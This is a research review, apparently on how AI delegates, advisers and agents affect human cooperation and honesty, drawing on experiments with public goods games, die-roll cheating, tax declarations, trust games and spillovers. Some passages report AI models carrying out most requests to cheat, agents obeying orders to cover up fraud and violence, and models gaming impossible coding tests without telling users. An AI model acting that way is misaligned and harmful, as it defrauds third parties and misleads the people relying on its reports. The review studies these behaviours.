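Machines might also make cooperation easier. In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) explored three ways of designing AI agents to do this. The study, published in *npj Complexity* in 2026, is a computer simulation with no human participants. Each of the 1,024 simulated players had some probability of contributing to a common pot. Players who earned more were more likely to pass their strategy on to the next generation, with occasional random changes. The researchers ran the simulation for 10,000 generations and varied the share of each player's partners who were AI agents.

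The players met in groups of five, and each could contribute 1 or nothing to a pot that the game multiplied by a number *r* and divided equally among them. A player who contributed 1 got back *r*/5 from that contribution, so contributing made sense for a selfish player only if *r* was at least 5.

Agents that always contributed made the pot larger, but the players were no more willing to contribute than before, because each player still got back only *r*/5 of her own contribution.

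When players could control the agents, they made the agents contribute and kept their own money. *Can AI make society less selfish?*, a Michigan State University press release about the study, says that offloading cooperation onto the agents made the situation worse. In the simulation, however, players started to contribute at about the same value of *r* with agents as without them. They would have kept their money anyway, so the agents did not crowd out any cooperation.

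Agents that copied the player did make cooperation easier. Let *k* be the number of other group members and *ρ* the share of them who are copying agents. When a player contributes 1, these agents contribute another *ρ* × *k* between them, and she gets back *r*/(*k* + 1) of every contribution. Contributing therefore pays if

*r* ≥ (*k* + 1) / (*ρk* + 1).

In a group of five, the threshold is 5 without copying agents. It falls to 2.5 if a quarter of the other members are copying agents, about 1.7 if half are, and 1 if all are.

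The same reasoning applies to the four-player game that Fischbacher and colleagues used, in which a player normally gets back 0.4 of each token she contributes. If one of the other three players were an agent that copied her contributions, it would add a second token for each of hers, and she would get back 0.8, still a loss. With two copying agents she would get back 1.2, so a completely selfish player would contribute everything.

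Hintze and Adami point out that cooperating becomes the selfish choice, so more cooperation does not mean that the players have become more generous. The copying agents work like an incentive, and without them the threshold in the model would return to 5. The simulated players have no wish to help for its own sake, so the model cannot show whether copying agents would crowd out or strengthen such a wish in people. Some conditional cooperators might trust each other more after seeing contributions rise, while others might conclude that everyone is contributing only because of the agents.

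The model also assumes that agents can observe and copy a player's behaviour perfectly. In real life they would usually have to respond to what the player did last time, and they might get it wrong. For example, a car could give way more readily to drivers who had recently given way, but it would have to recognise those drivers and judge whether they had given way on purpose.

Yasseri and colleagues think researchers still need to test copying as a mechanism in groups of people and AI systems. People might respond to copying agents as they do to each other, since the AI label made no detectable difference in the experiment by Mutzner and colleagues. But those participants saw only the group's total, and people who cannot tell that an agent is copying them may not realise that their own generosity makes it contribute.

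## Do people behave worse when an AI acts or advises for them?

People are often more dishonest when they can tell a machine what they want without saying how to get it. But people who program a machine to play a group game for them sometimes cooperate more than people who play for themselves. In one experiment, AI advice made players more generous, though human advice had a larger effect.

The cars in the driving experiment swerved according to a rule that the players had not chosen. But a delegate carries out its user's wishes, so the user has to decide what to ask for.

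### Vague instructions

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people ask machines to cheat for them. Most used a die-roll task in which participants saw ten rolls on a screen and reported each result, earning one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

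In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Each of the ten reports | about 95% |
| A program that followed rules | What to report for each number from 1 to 6 | about 75% |
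| A program that learned from examples | Whether to train it on honest reports, partly dishonest ones or all sixes | about 50% |
| A program with a goal | A setting on a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second experiment with 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it. About half did, and they cheated at similar rates. The share who delegated was the same for all three programs, although the researchers had expected it to be higher when the instructions could be vague. This suggests that few people delegated in order to cheat.

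Köbis and colleagues explain the results by pointing out that people pass up profitable lies partly because they do not want to see themselves, or be seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who writes rules for the program has to state that a 1 should become a 6, but someone who turns a dial towards profit only expresses a preference and leaves the program to work out which numbers to change. Suppose Tom asks his AI agent to do his tax return. If he has to write "leave out what I earned from repairing bicycles", he knows that he is cheating. If he writes "get my bill as low as you can", he can tell himself that he only asked for what a good accountant would do.

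The 15% figure makes people look worse than they were. Only one of the seven settings on the dial counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have been honest one time in seven, or about 14% of the time. But people did not choose at random. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports, in a summary with the same title as the study, that between a third and a half of the people who gave up full accuracy chose the maximum-profit setting, compared with the one in six expected by chance. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

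Participants may also have taken the dial as permission to pursue profit, since an experimenter who offers a setting called "maximize profit" seems to accept that some people will use it. Köbis and colleagues got similar results with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those labels also present profit as an ordinary option. Some participants may therefore have misjudged what the rules allowed rather than found an excuse to break them.

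People who wrote explicit rules also cheated more than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected, so vagueness cannot be the whole explanation. Perhaps it is easier to write one dishonest rule than to look at a low die roll and type a higher number each time.

### Human agents refuse more often

The first two experiments compared using a machine with doing the task oneself. To compare machines with human delegates, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write plain-language instructions, once for a human agent and once for a chatbot. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. People did not request significantly more cheating from the chatbot than from the human (*P* = 0.12). Independent readers who did not know which agent each instruction was for also saw no difference.

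Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus by following their instructions. They carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, while the language model GPT-4 carried out 93%, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. About 15 in every 100 instructions asked for full cheating, so at these rates human agents would carry out about six and GPT-4 fourteen. The gap remained when the researchers swapped the instructions meant for humans and machines, so it did not come from the wording. Many human agents gave up money to stay honest, which makes human refusal a check on the person giving the orders.

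The die-roll task had no obvious victim, so the researchers repeated the comparison with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35% of it to the Red Cross, a charity that most of them strongly supported. On average, participants intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%. This difference is statistically significant but small, and independent readers again did not notice it in the instructions. Human agents carried out 26% of the requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. Substitution cannot explain the unpaid tax, because the Red Cross needs the money whether a human or a machine declares the income.

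Rather than instruct a machine to cheat, people may also choose one that is already dishonest. In a supplementary experiment, participants picked an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Taxpayers could do this by switching to whichever tax program finds the largest refund.

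Köbis and colleagues expect machines to increase the total amount of cheating, even if people ask machines to cheat at the same rate as they ask humans. They think people will delegate more because machines make it easier, and that machines will refuse fewer dishonest requests than humans would. The researchers add that machines may also leave more evidence than human helpers, which could discourage some people.

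### Would current models refuse?

The language models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. Without extra safeguards, Llama 3.3 carried out 79% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each carried out 98% in this round of tests.

Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They put each warning either in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's request. The general reminder, which ChatGPT wrote by summarising the AI companies' own ethics statements, had a negligible to moderate effect, according to Scientific American. Any of the warnings made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the three newer models still mostly cheated unless the ban came at the end of the user's request. Companies cannot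 easily rely on such bans, because they would need to write one for every kind of cheating in advance.

More recent tests show large differences between models. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents were told to cover up fraud and violence for a company's profit. The agent complied in most of the experiments. GLM 4.7 always complied, while Kimi K2 Thinking did so half the time.

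*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave newer models impossible coding tasks, where a model could pass all the tests only by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts, and in 238 of them they reported the test that caused the problem. Three other models cheated 264 times in total and clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of those cases. No user had asked the models to cheat, so these results cover shortcuts the models took on their own, not their obedience to requests to cheat.

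Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the die-roll and tax experiments with current models, so the compliance rates of 2023 and 2024 models are a poor guide to what a given model would do now. The findings about people may last longer, since the programs with rules, examples and dials were not language models. If models began to refuse plain requests to cheat, some users might learn to make vague requests instead.

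### When delegation increases cooperation

Other experiments found that people behaved better through a machine. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) studied decisions about self-driving vehicles in which individual and collective interests conflicted. People cooperated more when programming their vehicles than when driving themselves. The researchers concluded that immediate selfish rewards were less prominent in people's minds while programming. The experiments had 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

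Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, used a game that resembles joint action against climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, all players keep what they have left. Otherwise there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. A player who gives 2 units every round keeps 20 if the group succeeds. One who gives nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference, but only 4 on average if the group fails.

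Some groups played the game themselves, and 8 of these 12 reached the target. In other groups, each player chose one of five ready-made agents to play all ten rounds, and 13 of these 15 reached it. In the remaining groups, each player set an agent's rules, and 7 of these 8 reached it. If the groups with ready-made agents had succeeded at the same rate as the groups that played themselves, 10 of the 15 would have reached the target, so the difference of three groups could easily be due to chance.

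Players choosing among ready-made agents picked the most generous agent, and one that gave only when others gave enough, more often than a model based on people's own play had predicted. Reciprocity was rarer among the 48 people who set their own agent's rules. About 10% of them wrote a rule that gave more when others gave more. About 41% wrote one that gave more when others gave less, to make up the shortfall, and 31% gave 2 units in every round. These rules can protect a group from the usual decline in contributions, because an agent that compensates does not punish others for giving too little. But the burden can fall unevenly, and earnings varied more among players with agents. Most of these players said they would rather play for themselves next time.

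Fernández Domingos and colleagues think delegation works as a commitment. Once a player has handed over the game, she cannot stop contributing partway through if she feels betrayed. However, *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which people could revise their agent's program. Those people still aimed for the target, and a bad first round seemed to affect them less than it affected people playing for themselves. So making a plan may help even when people are free to change it.

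People may behave more fairly when they program an agent because they choose in advance, not because a machine is involved. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite another study by de Melo, in which people behaved more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they dealt with others directly. They behaved just as fairly when they only stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Choosing in advance makes people consider many cases at once and see the general rule they are following, and a rule of always taking the larger share looks worse than a single decision to take it.

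Yet people who wrote rules for the die-roll program also chose in advance, for all six numbers, and they cheated more than people who reported for themselves. One explanation for both results is that deciding in advance spares people whatever they would have felt at the time. In a group game, that may be anger at someone who gives nothing, or the temptation to keep this round's money. In the die-roll task, it may be the discomfort of typing a false number. Researchers could test this by asking people to write down, before any roll and without a machine, what they will report for each number. If they cheat as much as people who write rules for a program, the extra cheating comes from deciding in advance rather than from using a machine.

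The two tasks also have different incentives. Cheating on a die roll always earns more money, while a player in the group game can lose nearly everything if too few people contribute. Studies of human delegates show a similar difference. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people dividing money tended to choose agents who would give away the least, and another in which delegation increased contributions towards a shared target. In several negotiation studies, people also designed more selfish software agents. Delegation therefore seems most likely to help when people share a goal they could miss through mistrust or impatience.

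### Advice from people and from chatbots

A person who receives advice still makes the decision herself and cannot claim that she did not know what would happen. Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, compared advice from people and from generative AI in three games: a dictator game, a two-player public goods game and a stag hunt. In the public goods game, each token contributed returned 0.75 tokens to each player. In the stag hunt, a player could take a safe 50 tokens or try for 100, which she received only if her partner also tried.

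Both human and AI advice made people more prosocial, but human advice had a larger effect, and people were more willing to pay for it. Babin and Chauhan report that advice made players 14% more likely to choose the cooperative option in the stag hunt, and raised giving by 19% in the public goods game and 8% in the dictator game. In their summary, they give these figures when discussing human advice but do not state the baseline, so the figures cannot be taken as the gap between human and AI advice.

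People also gave more specific and intuitive advice than the AI did and referred more to norms, while the AI guided players through the reasoning and discussed risk and strategy. The difference would matter most in the public goods game, where a player who reasons only about her own earnings keeps everything.

Human advice may also have worked by changing what players expected of each other. The human advisers had just played the same game, so a recommendation to cooperate was some evidence that other players would cooperate. A chatbot's recommendation provides little such evidence. In the stag hunt, trying for 100 tokens has the higher expected payoff once a player thinks her partner is more than 50% likely to do the same, so advice that raises her expectations can lead her to cooperate without making her any kinder.

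In at least one part of the experiment, players chose whether to read advice from a human or a chatbot, according to the instructions published with an earlier version, *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024). People who prefer human advice may already be more cooperative. The instructions mention GPT-4 and Google Bard as examples of chatbots, so the advice came from an earlier generation of AI. Giving players the same text, labelled as human advice for some and chatbot advice for others, would show whether they respond to the wording or to who they think wrote it. If the wording explains the difference, a chatbot that talked about what people owe each other could be as effective as a human adviser.

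### A changed norm or a cheaper excuse?

In the experiments on cheating, delegating to an AI probably made dishonesty easier to excuse rather than changing people's norms. The more plainly people had to state the dishonest act, the fewer of them asked for it, which suggests that they still thought it was wrong. After trying the plain-language tasks, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do them without an agent in future. But these results concern only what people asked for while delegating, so they do not show whether people became less honest afterwards.

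In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) directly measured a norm of sharing, rather than honesty. They asked 1,153 people in the UK how socially appropriate it was to give another person each possible share of £10. Participants could earn a bonus by guessing the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report the norm instead of their own opinion. Half of them judged decisions made by a person, and half judged decisions that a person had delegated to a language model.

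Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model made it. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits less appropriate when the model made them, and the difference was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones. Even the equal split scored about 0.2 points lower for the model, on a scale from −1 to 1. In a second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, participants found rejecting someone's offer no less acceptable when a model did it than when a person did.

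If people judge dishonesty as they judge selfish sharing, delegation may give Tom an excuse that satisfies him but not his neighbours. Their judgement alone wouldn't show how they would treat him. Their standards could still change if delegation became common. Some people might also stop declaring all their income if they expected everyone else's agent to cheat on taxes, even if they still thought everyone should declare it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test for such changes.

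For now, the evidence suggests that the design of the interface matters more than whether the delegate is an AI. People can set a profit dial without thinking much about the dishonest act, but writing a rule for each case makes them state it explicitly. Köbis and colleagues also recommend letting people do the task themselves, or making that the default. An agent could go further by showing Tom the income it was about to declare and asking him to confirm that it was correct, so that he could still lie but would have to do it himself.

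## Do people cooperate less with those who use AI?

In several experiments, people cooperated less with those who used AI, but the drops were modest and other experiments found none. People tended to expect less cooperation from someone when an AI was deciding on that person's behalf or might be advising them. In some games, people also gave less for reasons other than low expectations.

People who deal with an AI user may change their behaviour even if they don't use AI themselves. Suppose Maria, a conditional cooperator, plays the four-player public goods game and always gives three quarters of what she expects the others to give on average. If she expects 12 tokens, she gives 9. If she then hears that the others are consulting chatbots and expects only 8, she gives 6. She is as willing to reciprocate as before, but she contributes 3 fewer tokens. When the others see the lower total, they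 may cut their own contributions, which would make her low expectations self-fulfilling.

To test why people might cooperate less with AI users, researchers can add a question about expectations to Fischbacher and colleagues' method. If a partner's AI use lowers only what a player expects from that partner, accurate information about AI users might restore cooperation. If she gives less in response to the same generosity, her willingness to reciprocate has weakened.

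### When ChatGPT decides for the partner

The largest experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), involved 3,552 people. Of these, 2,905 played five two-player games, and the other 647 tried to tell AI decisions from human ones. In each game, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. That player still received the money, so treating ChatGPT less generously left a person with less money.

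The games included a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a simple trust game. In the ultimatum game, one player offered a second player a share of 10 points, and if the second player refused, both got nothing. In the coordination game, both players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five. When the use of AI was disclosed, players made one choice to apply if a human made their partner's decision and another to apply if ChatGPT made it.

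| What players did | A human decided for the partner | ChatGPT decided for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returned money in the trust game (out of 6 points) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Tried for the larger reward in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game (out of 10 points) | 4.81 | 4.53 |

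Expectations explain part of this. Players rated the AI as less trustworthy and less cooperative than humans, which is a good reason not to send it money or rely on it in a stag hunt. But expectations can't explain why players in the trust game returned about 8% less when ChatGPT had sent the money, since they had already received it and the sender had no further move. Players also said they cared less about equality when the AI made the decision. Perhaps they did not feel that the person behind ChatGPT had trusted them, and so saw no favour to return. However, the researchers found no clear fall in their overall measure of reciprocity.

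The low expectations of ChatGPT were only partly right. The early 2023 version always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and average expected earnings in those games were higher with the AI than without it, even though its partners were cautious. But in the trust game, ChatGPT often kept most of what it received, so people were right to send it less.

When players did not know whether a human or ChatGPT would decide, they behaved much as they did towards humans, although they expected many partners to delegate to ChatGPT. They gave only one answer, whereas players who knew who would decide answered once for a human and once for ChatGPT. Those players may have taken this as a hint to treat the two differently, which could partly explain the contrast between the groups.

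Players who could delegate to ChatGPT did so in 38% of decisions when their partner would know and 41% when their partner would not. They may have foreseen how partners would react, but delegating also spared them from writing a reason for their choice. Partners did not seem to mind the choice to delegate, since they were about as generous when a player had chosen to use ChatGPT as when the experimenters had assigned it at random. It also did not help to have ChatGPT imitate the player's preferences, based on seven questions such as whether the player preferred fairness or efficiency.

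### When others might be consulting an AI

In everyday life, people usually make the final decision themselves, and others don't know whether they asked a chatbot first. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026) studied this situation with 241 people recruited through the University of Bonn. They told 81 participants that nobody in their group was allowed to use AI, and another 80 that they themselves could not use it but some of the others might. The remaining 80 could use AI and knew that others might too.

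Everyone first played the public goods game once, with the same payoffs as in Fischbacher and colleagues' version. They then played a *weakest-link game*, in which a group's success depends on its least hard-working member. Each of four players has 20 hours and puts *g* of them into a joint project. If the lowest effort in the group is *m*, a player earns

20 − *g* + 1.6 × *m*.

If all four members put in 20 hours, each earns 32, but if one puts in nothing, the three who put in 20 earn nothing. A selfish player should therefore put in exactly as many hours as she expects from the member who puts in the fewest.

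People who could not use AI gave 7.39 tokens to the public good if others might use it, compared with 9.53 if nobody could, a fall of about 22%. In the weakest-link game, they chose 10.4 hours of effort instead of 12.62, about 18% less. (The paper gives 29% and 21% because it divides by the lower figure.) The evidence is not strong, because the fall in contributions was only just significant (*p* = 0.042), apparently in a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. The researchers had also predicted that effort would rise, because they thought an AI would show people that everyone gains from working hard.

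The share of conditional cooperators was similar in both groups, at 80% where others might use AI and 73% where nobody could. Free riders made up 13% and 12%, respectively. Most people in both groups were therefore willing to match what others gave, which suggests that those whose partners might use AI gave less because they had different beliefs about the others.

This explanation works well for the weakest-link game. People in the two groups were almost equally willing to match the effort of others, but the effort they expected fell from 11.38 hours to 9.41. Once the researchers controlled for what people expected and considered appropriate, the gap shrank from 2.2 hours to 0.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

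Lower expectations explain less in the public goods game, where expected contributions fell only from 7.79 tokens to 7.28. Conditional cooperators also matched others less closely, adding about 0.80 tokens for each extra token from the others instead of 0.94, though they started from a slightly higher level. The estimates imply that they would give 2 tokens less if everyone else gave 20, but only 0.3 less if the others gave the 7 or 8 tokens that people actually expected. Together, lower expectations and weaker matching account for less than half of the 2.14-token fall in contributions.

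People's estimate of what others considered an appropriate contribution also fell, from 8.64 tokens to 6.61, the clearest change in the experiment. Yet controlling for all the measured beliefs did not reduce the gap in contributions. People also felt less close to group members who might use AI, but this did not explain the gap either. These measures are imperfect because people answered the questions after deciding and may have adjusted their answers to justify their choices.

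People under the one-sided ban may have resented that it did not apply to everyone. If resentment lowered their contributions, people who were allowed to use AI should have given more, but they gave about as much, contributing 7.06 tokens and 10.84 hours. However, some of those allowed to use AI may have followed its advice, so the comparison does not rule out resentment.

### Are low expectations of AI users justified?

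Whether people cooperate less with AI users depends on which AI those users consult. Atella-Suri and Kube put the same decisions to two chatbots, 100 times each. In the public goods game, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing 43 times and everything 54 times. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no effort 81 times, while Gemini recommended the maximum 95 times. A player told only that her partner "may use AI" cannot tell which advice he got or whether he took it.

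An assistant's instructions also affect how much people cooperate. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested AI assistants with 1,283 people, who played a repeated game of shared risk in small groups. Assistants that encouraged cooperation raised contributions, but only for the first few rounds. Assistants that offered excuses for selfishness had a larger effect that lasted much longer. Caution towards someone with an unknown assistant is therefore not always prejudice, since the assistant may be encouraging them to be selfish.

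Some people expect AI to cooperate. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, the security writer Schneier (2026) quotes a study in which people played a strategic game against language models. Some participants said they based their choices on the models' reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, on the models' tendency to cooperate.

### Two experiments that found no fall

Mutzner and colleagues found that their AI label made no detectable difference to how much people contributed. Under both labels, contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens out of 100 and fell to between 30 and 40 over ten rounds. People gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and the label did not change how strongly they responded. The researchers call this result "bounded normative equivalence" because they expect it to hold only under certain conditions.

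Sample size alone probably does not explain why the Bonn result differed. The fall in Bonn was 2.14 tokens out of 20, or about 11% of what each player had, while Mutzner and colleagues could rule out an effect larger than 5%. The 5% limit may be somewhat too tight, because their analysis did not separately account for similarities between members of the same group.

A more likely reason is that Mutzner and colleagues' participants could see how the group was behaving, so they had little use for a label. They saw the group's total after every round, and when later asked what the others had given, their median answer was 40.8 tokens, compared with a true figure of 41.0. Participants in Bonn decided only once and had only the information about AI to go on.

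The same feedback also kept participants from rewarding or resenting the AI for its own contributions, because it showed only a group total. Depending on the group, the program gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average, but these differences had no clear effect on what people gave. If people barely reacted to a member who never contributed, it is less surprising that they did not react to the word "AI".

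Most members of each group in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment were human. Mutzner and colleagues cite another experiment, by Kinga Makovi and others, in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment alone did not close that gap, but rewards and punishment together did. The fourth player in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment was an AI, not a person who used one, so participants had no reason to wonder why another human had asked a machine for help.

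In the second experiment, *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) put a chatbot window on one player's screen in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma and told the other player about it. Cooperation did not change significantly, but players without the chatbot saw those who had it as less warm and more competitive, and expected less cooperation from them in the trust game.

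This may mean that people can think worse of AI users and still treat them the same. But the 484 participants were split across five conditions, with an average of fewer than 100 in each. An experiment of that size would usually fail to detect a drop of 7 percentage points, like the one Dvorak and colleagues found in the prisoner's dilemma. The result is therefore compatible with either a small drop in cooperation or none.

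### Do generous machines displace people or raise their standards?

In these games, people could not choose their partners. When they can, an AI that cooperates reliably might take partners away from humans, or it might push humans to become more generous to compete.

In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested both possibilities in three studies with 975 people. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and could keep them or invest them in one of two candidates. The investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could ask both candidates a question, such as how much they would give back. In mixed groups, half the candidates were AI agents running on the language model GPT-4o. Selectors met a different pair of candidates each round and could not recognise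 anyone from earlier rounds.

The AI candidates were better partners. In the first study, they returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates in the same groups. The AI candidates also kept their promises more reliably and wrote messages more than twice as long.

Nobody told these selectors that some candidates were AI, and they chose humans and AI about equally often. They could have done better by always choosing the candidate with the longer message. They attributed some of the AI's generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness to the AI. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues), a conference paper on the first two studies, reports that selectors in the last round expected 13.7 points from human candidates, who returned only 9.7.

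In the second study, some groups saw an icon that showed whether each candidate was human or AI. In the first two rounds, selectors in these groups chose a human 53% of the time and an AI 36% of the time. They did not expect the AI to return less, so low expectations cannot explain this initial preference. The preference reversed with experience, and in the second half of the game they chose an AI 54% of the time and a human 39%.

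Labelled AI displaced people, but this looks more like substitution than crowding out. Selectors moved their money to partners who returned more of it, and nothing suggests they became less willing to trust a human who would return as much.

Competing with AI did not make human candidates more generous. When the AI was unlabelled, they returned about as much as candidates in groups without AI. When it was labelled, they returned less in later rounds, which made up for the earnings they lost by being chosen less often. In the third study, which ran for 18 rounds instead of 10, returning less no longer made up for this, and their earnings fell in the second half.

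Jiang and colleagues suggest that human candidates faced their own social dilemma. Because selectors could not recognise individuals, a candidate who returned more bore the whole loss, while all human candidates shared the improved reputation. The same conflict arises in a public goods game. The experiment did not allow for personal reputations, but neighbours know each other, so Maria could gain from being more reliable than Tom's agent.

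### The trouble with disclosure

People who disclose that they use AI can earn less as a result. In Dvorak and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperated earned 5 points if the partner also cooperated and 1 point otherwise. Suppose a player lets ChatGPT decide for him, and it cooperates. If his partner knows, she cooperates 49% of the time, and he can expect about 3.0 points. If she doesn't know and cooperates as often as she would with a human, he can expect about 3.2. Disclosure lowers his expected earnings by about 9%, even though ChatGPT cooperates with her.

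Each user therefore has a reason to keep quiet about using AI, even though everyone else would benefit from knowing. The European Union's AI Act tries to address this by requiring disclosure of AI involvement in some settings. Dvorak and colleagues argue that such rules may reduce cooperation unless people have another reason for trust, such as independent testing of the AI.

Letting people hide their use of AI protects cooperation only while they give each other the benefit of the doubt. In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, cooperation did not fall when nobody knew who was using AI, but in Atella-Suri and Kube's experiment in Bonn, the mere possibility that others were using it reduced cooperation. The difference may lie in who had access. Dvorak and colleagues' players all had ChatGPT's support in some of their decisions, whereas Atella-Suri and Kube drew people's attention to a tool that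 they lacked but others might have. If such suspicion became common, hidden use would also harm people who never use AI, because their partners could not tell them apart from those who do.

Hidden AI use also prevents people from learning who is reliable. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the label put selectors off at first but later helped them discover that the AI was reliable. Without the label, selectors continued to misjudge both human and AI candidates. Over 18 rounds they increasingly kept their points instead of investing them, especially those who misjudged the candidates most. The withdrawal was limited, since they still invested in about nine out of ten rounds in the second half. But if people stop trusting anyone because they cannot tell who is reliable, reliable humans lose as well.

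People who hide their use of AI may also be found out. The 647 people who judged decisions from Dvorak and colleagues' games could rarely recognise an AI decision when they saw only the decision. When they also saw a written reason for each one, they did better than chance in every game except the one with the planets. They could do so because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's. Current models may be harder to recognise. None of these experiments tested how people react when they find out that a partner has concealed his use of AI, and they could react worse than if he had told them at the start.

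A more useful disclosure would help people predict what their partner will do. People in Bonn who were told only that their partner "may use AI" had to guess, since one chatbot usually advised giving nothing and another often advised giving everything. Atella-Suri and Kube propose comparing this vague notice with telling people whether their partner actually used AI, and with telling them what the AI advised. They also suggest giving everyone in a group the same AI recommendation, or equal access to the same tools. If Tom tells Maria that an agent worded his message but that he decided himself to clean the courtyard on Saturday, she has much less reason to doubt that he will turn up.

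## Does dealing with machines change how people treat others afterwards?

In most experiments, dealing with an AI slightly changed how people treated others for at least a few minutes afterwards. People who had just dealt with an AI judged a stranger's work more harshly, punished wrongdoers less often and cooperated less with a new partner than people who thought they had just dealt with a human. None of these experiments tested whether the effects lasted until the next day.

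A *spillover* occurs when dealing with one person or machine changes how people then treat others. Suppose Maria snaps at a chatbot and then at the baker. She may have been rude to the chatbot only because she thinks it has no feelings to hurt, but that doesn't explain her rudeness to the baker, who has feelings and had no part in the earlier exchange. A spillover is therefore closer to norm erosion than a fall in cooperation with machines or their users is, because neither substitution nor distrust of AI users can explain it. It could still be a passing mood.

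### Rating a stranger's joke

Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, gave 1,261 people two and a half minutes to work with a chat partner on a funny caption for a photograph. They told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex. Everyone actually chatted with GPT-4, which had slightly different instructions for each group so that Alex would sound human. Participants then rated the caption "Im bearly full!", which another participant, Taylor, had supposedly written.

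Those who thought they had worked with an AI rated Taylor lower, by 0.24 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, the difference was 0.24 when Taylor would see the rating and 0.21 when only the researchers would. With an effect of this size, a random person from the "Alex" group would rate Taylor higher than a random person from the AI group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference.

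People were also more demanding towards the AI than towards Alex, by about half a standard deviation, and treated it more as a tool. Tey and colleagues think this attitude carried over to Taylor. That is plausible, but their main analysis does not show whether the most demanding people were also the harshest judges. No group wrote captions alone, so it is unclear whether the AI made people harsher or a few minutes of joking with Alex made them kinder to the next participant.

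### Ten rounds with a bot, then ten with a person

*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports the largest test, two experiments with 4,171 people in total. Participants played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner they were told was either a bot or a human, then ten rounds with a new partner who really was human. Whatever they were told, the first partner was always a simple program. It always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the participant's previous move.

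People who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the new human partner. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of the other participants in the first experiment and 0.74 times in the second. At those odds, someone who would otherwise cooperate in 60% of rounds would cooperate in about 42% in the first experiment and 53% in the second.

The smaller effect, from the second experiment, is the better estimate. In the first experiment, the researchers paired people whose first partners had been of the same kind, so two people who had both played with a bot could discourage each other. These people were also more likely to suspect that their new partner was not a real person. In the second experiment, the researchers paired people at random and found no overall difference in suspicion, but people who had played with a bot still cooperated less.

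The first partner's behaviour also mattered. In the second experiment, people whose partner had played tit for tat had 1.93 times the odds of cooperating with the next person, compared with people whose partner had chosen at random. This held equally for bots and supposed humans. Multiplying 0.74 by 1.93 gives about 1.4, so a bot that reciprocated left people more cooperative than a supposed human who chose at random, and a supposed human who reciprocated left them more cooperative still. The benefit of a good first partner was gone by about the fifth round of the new game, but people whose first partner had always defected were still cooperating less at the end.

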